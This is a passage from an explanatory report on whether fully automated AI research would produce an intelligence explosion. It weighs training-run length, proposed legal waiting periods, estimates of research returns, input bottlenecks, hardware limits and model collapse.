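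The argument assumes that training runs have already been getting shorter as AI took over research. Davidson also built a spreadsheet model of the opposite case, in which full automation arrives suddenly, after a 100-day training run. From then on, half of the computing power goes into finding better algorithms and half into further training. A new algorithm makes future training more effective but can't improve the 100 days already completed, so the start is slow. According to the note's table, effective training computation is only 1.6 times its initial level after 60 days and 2.5 times after 100, and it reaches 13 times after 200. (The accompanying text gives a hundredfold increase for the last of these.)

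The next table shows how many months after full automation software efficiency becomes infinite in the model. If AI labour stayed at its initial level, efficiency would double about every month, which Davidson considers about ten times the 2025 pace.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
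| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if it starts after a 100-day training run, and about twice as long if it starts after a 30-day run. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training runs still take about three months when it begins. Shorter runs would make such a fast explosion more plausible, as would large gains from techniques that need no retraining, such as better prompts, tools or fine-tuning.

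None of these dates conflicts with Ord's theorem, because the spreadsheet has no minimum generation time. Its model trains continuously and benefits from each new algorithm immediately. The other calculation, with six doublings instead of five, lets training times halve indefinitely. Both show that retraining need not stop acceleration if developers can keep shortening it. Forethought's note acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if training doesn't parallelise well enough. Ord, who discusses a similar proposal by Davidson and Daniel Eth, expects training times to reach a limit, which would end the singular phase early.

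A minimum training time could still take a long while to limit progress. Suppose that no training run can take less than a week. Shortening runs from 13 weeks to one takes 3.7 halvings. On Davidson's central estimate, with six doublings of software efficiency per halving, efficiency would rise almost five-million-fold before runs reached that minimum, if software could improve that far at all. Runs would reach a minimum of two months after about a tenfold gain.

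Techniques that need no retraining are harder to assess. If they could sustain progress by themselves, the length of a training run would hardly matter. Ord thinks they would soon run out, but he argues from plausibility, not measurements. Davidson leaves them out of the retraining model.

### A floor set by law

Governments could deliberately lengthen the rounds. Anthropic's chief executive proposed this in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines five principles for legislation on the most advanced AI. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company that had trained a much stronger model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei compares the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", as quoted in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*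 (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

A pause in AI development, which Amodei rejects as infeasible and undesirable, stops the spending and so breaks the finite-time argument's assumption of a minimum rate for as long as it lasts. A waiting period interferes with a different part of the argument, because it lengthens the loop while spending continues.

If every round of improvement had to include the wait, a 60-day wait would allow at most six rounds a year and a 90-day wait at most four. That would rule out infinite capability, but the yearly gain would still depend on how much each round achieved. Six doublings would multiply capability by 64, and six tenfold gains would multiply it by a million. The wait would also matter more as AI research sped up. A 60-day wait would lengthen a one-year round by about a sixth, but it would make a two-week round last 74 days, more than five times as long.

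In practice, the wait would not hold up every improvement, because laboratories could keep doing research with the best model they had already deployed, which would be only slightly weaker than the new one. Gould and Bostock added the wait to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that produces scenarios of AI development. They found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37. These figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but the mechanism is general. The wait holds back only the additional help the newest model would have given.

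Anthropic has voluntarily adopted the 14-day version for each of its models that advances the frontier. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company is also postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and optimistically assumes that the dangerous period will last six more model generations. On the generous assumption that each wait delays progress by its full length, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, far more than the 126 days that Gould and Bostock found.

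A national law would also leave foreign laboratories free to keep their rounds short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers the proposal a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks international coordination is probably necessary.

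Ord suggests the less restrictive measure of requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. A regulator would need those figures to know whether a 60-day wait lengthens a round by a sixth or makes it five times as long.

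## Whether the returns to research are high enough

Even if rounds are short, an explosion requires each one to improve the AI enough. Economists have a standard model of research for weighing the extra labour from better AI against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones proposed the model in 1995. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−d),

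where A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ sets the overall speed.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how well people can do research in parallel. (It is unrelated to the λ in Burtsev's formula for delays.) If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If d is 0.5, each doubling of technology lowers the percentage growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by about 29%.

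If the number of researchers stays fixed, technology's percentage growth rate therefore keeps falling. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by about r% a year, where r = λ/d is the returns to research. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research drives it, but it can be sustained only if the number of researchers keeps growing, which the model takes as given.

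AI could remove this dependence on a growing human workforce by doing the research itself. Ord shows how, taking A to be the efficiency of AI software and assuming that AI supplies all the research labour. If K is the available computing power, labour is L = K·A, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

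dA/dt = δK^λ · A^(1+λ−d).

With K fixed, this is the power law with growth exponent p = 1 + λ − d. The exponent p exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than d, that is, when r is above 1. In that case, each doubling of the research done so far more than doubles efficiency, which provides more than enough extra labour for the next doubling of research.

The table shows one case below the threshold, one at it and one above it. In all three, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

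| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea-difficulty exponent, d | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Growth exponent, p | 0.85 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 11% longer | the same | 7% shorter |
| Thousandfold gain | 8.3 years | 5.0 years | 3.7 years |
| Millionfold gain | 32 years | 10 years | 5.6 years |
| Infinite | never | never | 7.5 years |

An r of 0.8 rules out lasting acceleration, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in just over eight years. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. Halving both λ and d in the last column would leave r at 1.2, but efficiency would become infinite after almost 15 years instead of 7.5.

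This model describes an explosion in labour rather than intelligence. Ord points out that AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent, so the model may understate what is possible. But the model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

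### How researchers have estimated r

If research labour and technology both grow steadily, r is technology's growth rate divided by labour's. For instance, if efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried this method and more careful ones on five kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing power, and measured research input by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, a ratio of 2.4. But efficiency grew very unevenly, with a large jump in 2020 when the developers added a neural network. A statistical model fitted to 255 measurements of the engine's strength gave an r of only 0.83.

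For computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions), Erdil and colleagues had only one overall figure for progress in each field. They measured research input by the number of people who had written relevant papers. With so little data, the results depend heavily on the team's starting assumptions. The highest estimate, 3.54 for SAT solvers, is especially weak because its two-year doubling time comes from combining Moore's law with a statement in another paper that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

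*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, cites these estimates for its default return of 1.25, with λ at 0.4 and d at 0.32. If AI did all the research, these values would give a growth exponent of 1.08.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared software progress in several fields with the growth in human researchers. They concluded that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which puts r above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjusted the historical evidence for shortages of computing power and for AI becoming smarter, and estimated that r is between 0.4 and 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that progress would at first accelerate under full automation. That figure follows almost directly from the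 range, since spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, as they did, puts 58% of it above 1.

Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, is the newest. It divides the growth of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth of staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold. Taking logarithms of both gives an r of 1.07. The efficiency figure pools four estimates that disagree widely. Divided by the same staff growth, each would give a different r:

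- 1.36, from the falling price of running models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware;
- 1.15, from the falling amount of computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard;
- 1.07, from the same kind of measurement in computer vision;
- 0.10, from improvements to language models that help equally at every scale.

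The last figure is low because it leaves out most of the recorded progress. Between 2012 and 2023, the improvements in that study made training 6,930 times more efficient, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Such gains might shrink if computing power stopped growing.

The next table compares the estimates. The ranges for the four fields with a single data point are 90% intervals. The range for Eth and Davidson and the two 2025 estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill come from Tadepalli's comparison of published work.

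| Estimate | Software | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engine, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| | Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| | Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| | SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Mainly computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
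| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below 1. The ranges understate the uncertainty, because they assume a particular measure of research input. Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field, the number of people at the leading projects can grow much faster than the number in the whole field, since it starts from a lower base. Counting only the people at the leading projects therefore gives a lower r. Varying only staff growth, within the range Tadepalli considers plausible, gives values of r from 0.80 to 1.44.

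Tadepalli's figure is also a simple ratio of growth rates, the method that overstated r about threefold for Stockfish. The two rates cover different periods, with staff growth measured since late 2022 and prices from April 2024 to November 2025.

Even an r above 1 may not be enough. Tadepalli treats research as a set of tasks, only some of which AI can do, and finds that AI must quickly become able to do more tasks and to do each with less computing power. If AI needs less computing power but can't take on new tasks, the tasks left to humans hold back progress. If it takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power has to cover more work. Each improvement has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1.

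Tadepalli's central estimate for the second return, based on the growing length of tasks that AI can complete, is 3.45, well above the threshold, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. In a simulation that drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and old to estimate that. The rate of efficiency progress affected the results most. None of the draws in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

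### How falling returns end an acceleration

All of these estimates describe past research, and r may fall as software improves. Some kinds of software have little room left to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip.

Davidson and Houlden include a ceiling in their model by subtracting a fixed amount from r each time efficiency doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. They guess the ceiling lies between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. Progress stops accelerating once r falls below 1, which may happen long before software nears the ceiling.

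Suppose the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings, and r starts at the paper's median of 1.2. Then r drops below 1 after six doublings, when efficiency has risen 64-fold. With λ at 0.6, the pace of progress peaks only about 27% above its starting level. If r starts at 2.4 instead, the acceleration lasts for 20 doublings, or a millionfold gain, and the pace peaks at about 23 times its starting level. Both starting values of r are well within the paper's range.

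With r near the median, most of the speed has to come from the initial jump when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden expect this jump to make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of ordinary AI progress will happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth will.

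*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes for convenience that r declines steadily, and says this could be too aggressive or too conservative. The position of the ceiling is even less certain. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of its authors agreed that the true uncertainty about the ceiling was much greater than the model allowed, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The paper also reports that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. In the example where r starts at 1.2, progress accelerates for a little under two orders of magnitude.

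### Multiplying the links in a loop

A single number for r doesn't show the steps by which better software leads to better research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates these steps using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

In their basic model, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. Suppose 1% more efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up the search by 0.7%. The strength of the whole loop is the product of these two elasticities, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If either were zero, the loop would have no effect.

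Existing algorithms also affect the search directly, because past discoveries can make the next one harder or easier to find. In Jones's equation, this second loop has an elasticity of 1 − d. If d is 0.5, the two loops total 0.56 + 0.5 = 1.06. Progress accelerates when the total is above 1, as it is here. If 1% more capability sped up the search by only 0.6%, the total would be 0.98 and progress would slow down.

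The standard model is the special case in which capability means the amount of AI labour. The first loop then has a strength of λ, and the condition becomes λ + 1 − d > 1, or r > 1.

When computing power can grow, it adds more feedback loops, because the money that better AI earns can buy more chips and data. These loops can push progress past the threshold even if the software loop alone falls short. In an example from Erdil and colleagues, output pays for new capital, such as machines, and capital also drives research. Growth becomes explosive when r plus the exponent on capital exceeds 1, so an r of 0.7 would suffice if that exponent were 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues expect these broader economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop.

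They also roughly calculate whether the software loop already sustains itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both historically tripled each year, so each tripling of efficiency has required a tripling of effort. For the loop to sustain itself, seven extra points must therefore make AI useful enough to triple research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

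The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did little or nothing to speed up engineers. Anthropic's engineers more recently reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. To meet the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to multiply research effort almost twelvefold.

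Cunningham and colleagues think that the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which strengthens the conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself. But the conclusion also depends on efficiency tripling each year. The paper cites another estimate that counts every stage of model development and puts the gain at tenfold each year. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold would be about 7% per point, and 9% would exceed it.

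The authors also believe the loop is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two of the authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

### Burtsev's four scenarios

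Burtsev's reproduction number, q, plays the same role as r. If capability is the logarithm of software efficiency and there are no delays, q is exactly λ/d. But Burtsev lets it change as AI improves:

q = a · χ · (1 − x) / 2.

Here x is capability on the same scale as before, from 0 today to 1 at the limit, with AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8. The recursive gain, a, is how strongly better AI could speed up research if nothing got in the way. The closure, χ, is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, review and deployment. Burtsev assumes that χ rises from one half today towards 1 as developers get better at using AI's contributions. As x grows, the remaining headroom, 1 − x, shrinks. The product of χ and 1 − x is largest when x is about 0.2, so q peaks well before AGI and then declines.

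The four scenarios differ only in a. The first row of the table is the baseline without feedback.

| Scenario | a | Highest q | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weakly self-amplifying | 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

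Feedback can matter without amplifying itself. In the smooth-scaling scenario, q stays well below 1, yet ASI follows AGI about 19 years sooner than in the baseline. In the next scenario, q is above 1 only while x rises from about 0.1 to 0.3, and it has fallen to about 0.75 by AGI. But the earlier gains remain, and the wait for ASI shrinks from 72 years to 12.

Like the baseline, the scenarios are only illustrations. No direct estimates constrain the path of χ or the values of a, which Burtsev chose to produce different kinds of behaviour. When χ is close to 1, a rise of 0.1 in capability, a fifth of the distance from today to AGI, multiplies research productivity by 1.05 if a is 0.5 and by 4.5 if a is 15.

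### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. Erdil and colleagues re-examined its data on the United States, where research effort grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014 while productivity grew by only 1.41%. Bloom and his co-authors put r at about 0.32, assuming λ is 1, which makes d about 3.1. If AI software followed the same law, each doubling of efficiency would take more than four times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took six months, a thousandfold gain would take about 320,000 years.

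Erdil and colleagues doubt that the data can support such a precise figure. They could not statistically rule out that research effort, as Bloom's team measured it, had no effect on productivity. Research effort and productivity also rise together so closely that, for estimating λ and d separately, 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations. This criticism weakens the case for a low r without supporting a high one. The American economy may also be a poor guide to software, for which every estimate in the earlier table is higher.

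AI research also shows evidence of diminishing returns. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that researchers can't repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little more progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly.

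The experiment shows one generation of agents running out of ideas. The feedback loop depends on whether a better generation would find ideas its predecessor missed, and spending more on the same agents can't show that. Returns could also worsen around the human level, since text written by people offers less guidance on how to surpass them.

According to Davidson and Houlden, Yudkowsky drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth in 2013 to argue that an explosion would happen and would last "months or years, or days or seconds". In 2014, Bostrom was uncertain how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take, but considered days or weeks plausible. These arguments predate modern language models, and the lowest of the software estimates has since come from chess.

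Davidson and his co-authors reply more directly that their models already include diminishing returns, through d. They use the models to work out whether the extra labour from better AI outweighs those diminishing returns. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find shows that d is above zero, but lasting acceleration is ruled out only if d is at least as large as λ. Ruling out reaching a fixed target within a few decades would require d to be considerably larger still, because an r of 0.8, which is below the threshold for lasting acceleration, still allows a thousandfold gain in just over eight years.

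## Bottlenecks that self-improvement does not remove

The law dA/dt = kA^p has a single variable, so the constant k has to stand for everything else that research uses. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data and three uses of computing power: running experiments, running AI researchers and training new models. Computing power also needs electricity. Better software doesn't automatically bring more of any of these, and whether they hold back a self-improving system depends on how well extra AI labour can make up for them. In the standard model of research, AI labour is the only input apart from existing technology, so the model assumes that shortages of the others can't slow progress.

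### How well one input can replace another

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If engineers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, and a laboratory responds by using 2% more computing power per engineer, σ is 2. If the laboratory needs the two in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers, σ is 0. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

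The usual formula for research effort F, with K now standing for experimental computing power and L for labour, is

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on computing power. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort then approaches γ^(σ/(σ−1)) · K, however much labour there is.

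In the table, K stays at 1 and γ is one half. The entries are research effort.

| AI labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 17 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 88 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 512 | unlimited | unlimited |

With σ at 0.5, the first tenfold increase in labour raises research effort to 1.8, and a further hundred-thousandfold increase adds only 0.2. With σ at 0.9, research effort still has a ceiling, but remains far below it even with a million units of labour.

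Near a ceiling, better AI no longer adds to research effort, and the growth exponent p falls from 1 + λ − d to 1 − d. In the earlier example, with λ = 0.6 and d = 0.5, efficiency rises a thousandfold in 3.7 years and a millionfold in 5.6, and becomes infinite after 7.5. If σ is 0.5 and progress starts at the same speed, efficiency never becomes infinite. A thousandfold gain takes 31 years and a millionfold gain takes almost 1,000 years. With σ at 0.9, the same gains take 13 and 139 years, so the delay depends heavily on σ.

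### What is essential and hard to improve

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) draws on William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower sectors, perhaps including many services, take up more of it. Overall growth then depends increasingly on the slow sectors. Aghion, Jones and Jones write that growth may therefore be constrained by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

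Producing ideas also takes several steps, so the same reasoning applies. Even if AI automates most of these steps, the rest can still prevent explosive growth. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites work by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who used historical American data to confirm that uneven innovation across sectors has slowed overall productivity growth.

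Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. He attributes the difference to "weak links", the parts of a job that computers don't speed up. He considers an acceleration in economic growth distinctly possible, but expects weak links to slow it.

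These examples come from economies full of work that is hard to automate. AI research might have fewer weak links because so much of it is done on computers. Experiments are the most obvious candidate for a weak link.

### Computing power for experiments

A laboratory that gains a million AI researchers but no chips could design far more experiments than it could run. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out how much this matters from the behaviour of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Using 27 annual observations, they estimated how far the companies shifted from staff towards research computing power as relative prices changed. They found an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes.

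Whitfill and Wu's other version of the model addresses the objection that researchers may need to run experiments almost as large as the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage, even though chips got cheaper. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

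The two results have opposite implications for an explosion driven by software alone:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one that r exceeds 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 when γ is one half.
- If σ is below 1, d has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Human researchers alone would then produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

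The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant in the data, even though the second version is supposed to measure how much that number matters. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

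The first version relies less on the assumed ratio. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed drastically. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from the limited data that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do.

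One reply is that researchers can run smaller experiments. If they can predict how a method will perform at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model and note that a fixed factor, however large, doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. It raises the ceiling only once, so to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to learn from ever smaller tests. With λ = 0.6, d = 0.5 and σ below 1, every doubling of software efficiency would have to yield over 78% more useful experiments from the same chips.

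Finding improvements in training efficiency through small tests may be difficult, because most of the recorded gains came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Small tests could easily have missed the value of those changes.

AI researchers might also choose experiments better by thinking more carefully about which ideas to test. But if one experiment in ten now succeeds, perfect choice would produce at most ten times as many successes, although each might be more valuable. Both replies make a substantial speed-up plausible despite fixed computing power, but neither shows that acceleration could continue indefinitely.

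### More automated tasks and cheaper automated work

Human work can be a bottleneck in the same way as chips. Tadepalli adapts the task model of Aghion and his co-authors to AI research, holding the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed. AI can improve in capability (the share of research tasks it can do) or in efficiency (how much it achieves on those tasks per unit of computing power). Doing the same task better counts as efficiency. The tasks are complements, and Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model.

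Suppose humans still have to do a share m of the tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed

m^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the humans could produce alone. That is about 6 times when they do half the tasks, and 367 times when they do a tenth. Output also can't exceed the total supply of labour, human and AI combined. The table applies Tadepalli's formula for the best division of labour. AI labour is a multiple of human labour, and output is a multiple of what humans produce alone.

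| AI labour | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.9 | 363 | 92,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | 134,000 |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, raising its labour from ten to a million times the human amount lifts output from 4.3 to 5.9. When AI labour is only ten times the human amount, automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% adds almost nothing. Both returns have to exceed 1 because more AI labour and more automation cannot substitute for each other.

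The efficiency return is r, which Tadepalli estimates at 1.07. Estimating the capability return requires measuring how fast the human share shrinks. Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses the time horizon, which METR measures at a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli infers from the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to computing power.

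On these figures, each doubling of cumulative research input divides the human share by about 2.5 and raises the ceiling on output about elevenfold. An elevenfold increase is about 3.45 doublings, so the capability return is about 3.45. Even if tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the return would still be about 1.35.

Efficiency has hardly any margin, since a return about 6% lower would rule out an explosion in the model. The table breaks down Tadepalli's 200,000 random draws by which conditions held:

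| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, giving an explosion | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

The capability estimate relies on the strong assumption that the pattern in METR's software and research tasks holds for all of AI research, including projects much longer than any of the timed tasks. The model may also understate what AI could do, because it always leaves some share of the tasks to humans. If AI became better than the best humans at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as a gain in efficiency.

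A more serious omission is the computing power needed for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, chips only run AI researchers, so the 49% figure depends on the assumption that experiments are not a bottleneck. If Whitfill and Wu's second version is right, an explosion could fail to happen even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

### When the scarce inputs can grow

These ceilings hold only while the supply of chips is fixed. The supply would grow over several years, and AI could help design and produce the chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an innovation network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive.

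A network of sectors can accelerate even if no sector could do so alone. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and 10% more AI labour eventually makes software 7% more efficient and chips 4% faster. Either improvement alone would increase AI labour by less than the original 10%. Together they increase it by 11%, since the faster chips also run the better software, so the next round of improvement is larger than the last.

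In the model by Davidson and colleagues, higher output also funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other research produced a singularity within six years. The result holds even if AI can't yet do some tasks, provided that automation advances fast enough.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for the loop that improves chip technology and 80% for the loop that produces more chips. These odds are rough judgements rather than measurements, and the two chip loops are likely to be slower than the software loop.

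Burtsev shows how slow construction could hold back fast software. Data centres need power, cooling and networking, and builders can't expand these as quickly as programmers can improve code. For illustration, he assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that available effective computing power grows by about 28% a year. He applies these assumptions to his weakly self-amplifying scenario, in which software takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to ASI.

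The delay depends on how much computing power is available when the software reaches AGI, relative to what AGI needs. The dates below follow from his assumptions if software progress continues unaffected. All times are in years.

| Available computing power, relative to AGI's needs | Delay to AGI | From AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 0 | 11.8 |
| 2 times | 0 | 15.6 |
| 0.75 times | 1.2 | 18.4 |

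The faster software improves, the more hardware limits progress. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software takes less than half a year to get from AGI to ASI. Under the same hardware assumptions, if ASI needs eight times the computing power of AGI, hardware would take about ten years to catch up, so a software explosion would produce designs for a superintelligence years before anyone could run it.

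This conclusion relies on the hundredfold requirement, which Burtsev chose for illustration. The figure is meant to include savings from better algorithms, but a self-improving system might find very large savings. If ASI needed only eight times as much computing power as AGI, a company that already had that much could run it immediately. Burtsev also treats infrastructure only as a limit on deployment, but a shortage could weaken the feedback itself if it left too few chips for testing new ideas.

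### Learning from self-generated data

A self-improving language model can write as much training data as its owner will pay for, but *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that this is not enough. A new model trained only to predict its predecessor's text does best by giving every possible text the same probability as the predecessor did, so perfect training produces a copy of the predecessor.

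A model trained on a finite sample of an older model's answers can turn out worse than the older model. Suppose the older model gives a certain answer one time in a thousand, and the new model learns from 1,000 of its answers. There is a 37% chance that the rare answer is missing from the sample. If the new model just reproduces the frequencies it sees, it will never give that answer, and neither will any successor trained the same way.

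Zenil and colleagues' measure of diversity is effectively the probability that two random answers differ. In this simple case, diversity falls on average by a fraction 1/N each generation, where N is the sample size. With 1,000 samples, half the diversity disappears in about 690 generations. Researchers call such degeneration model collapse. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in which a model produces many successful solutions to easy tasks and few to hard ones, so its training data become increasingly unbalanced.

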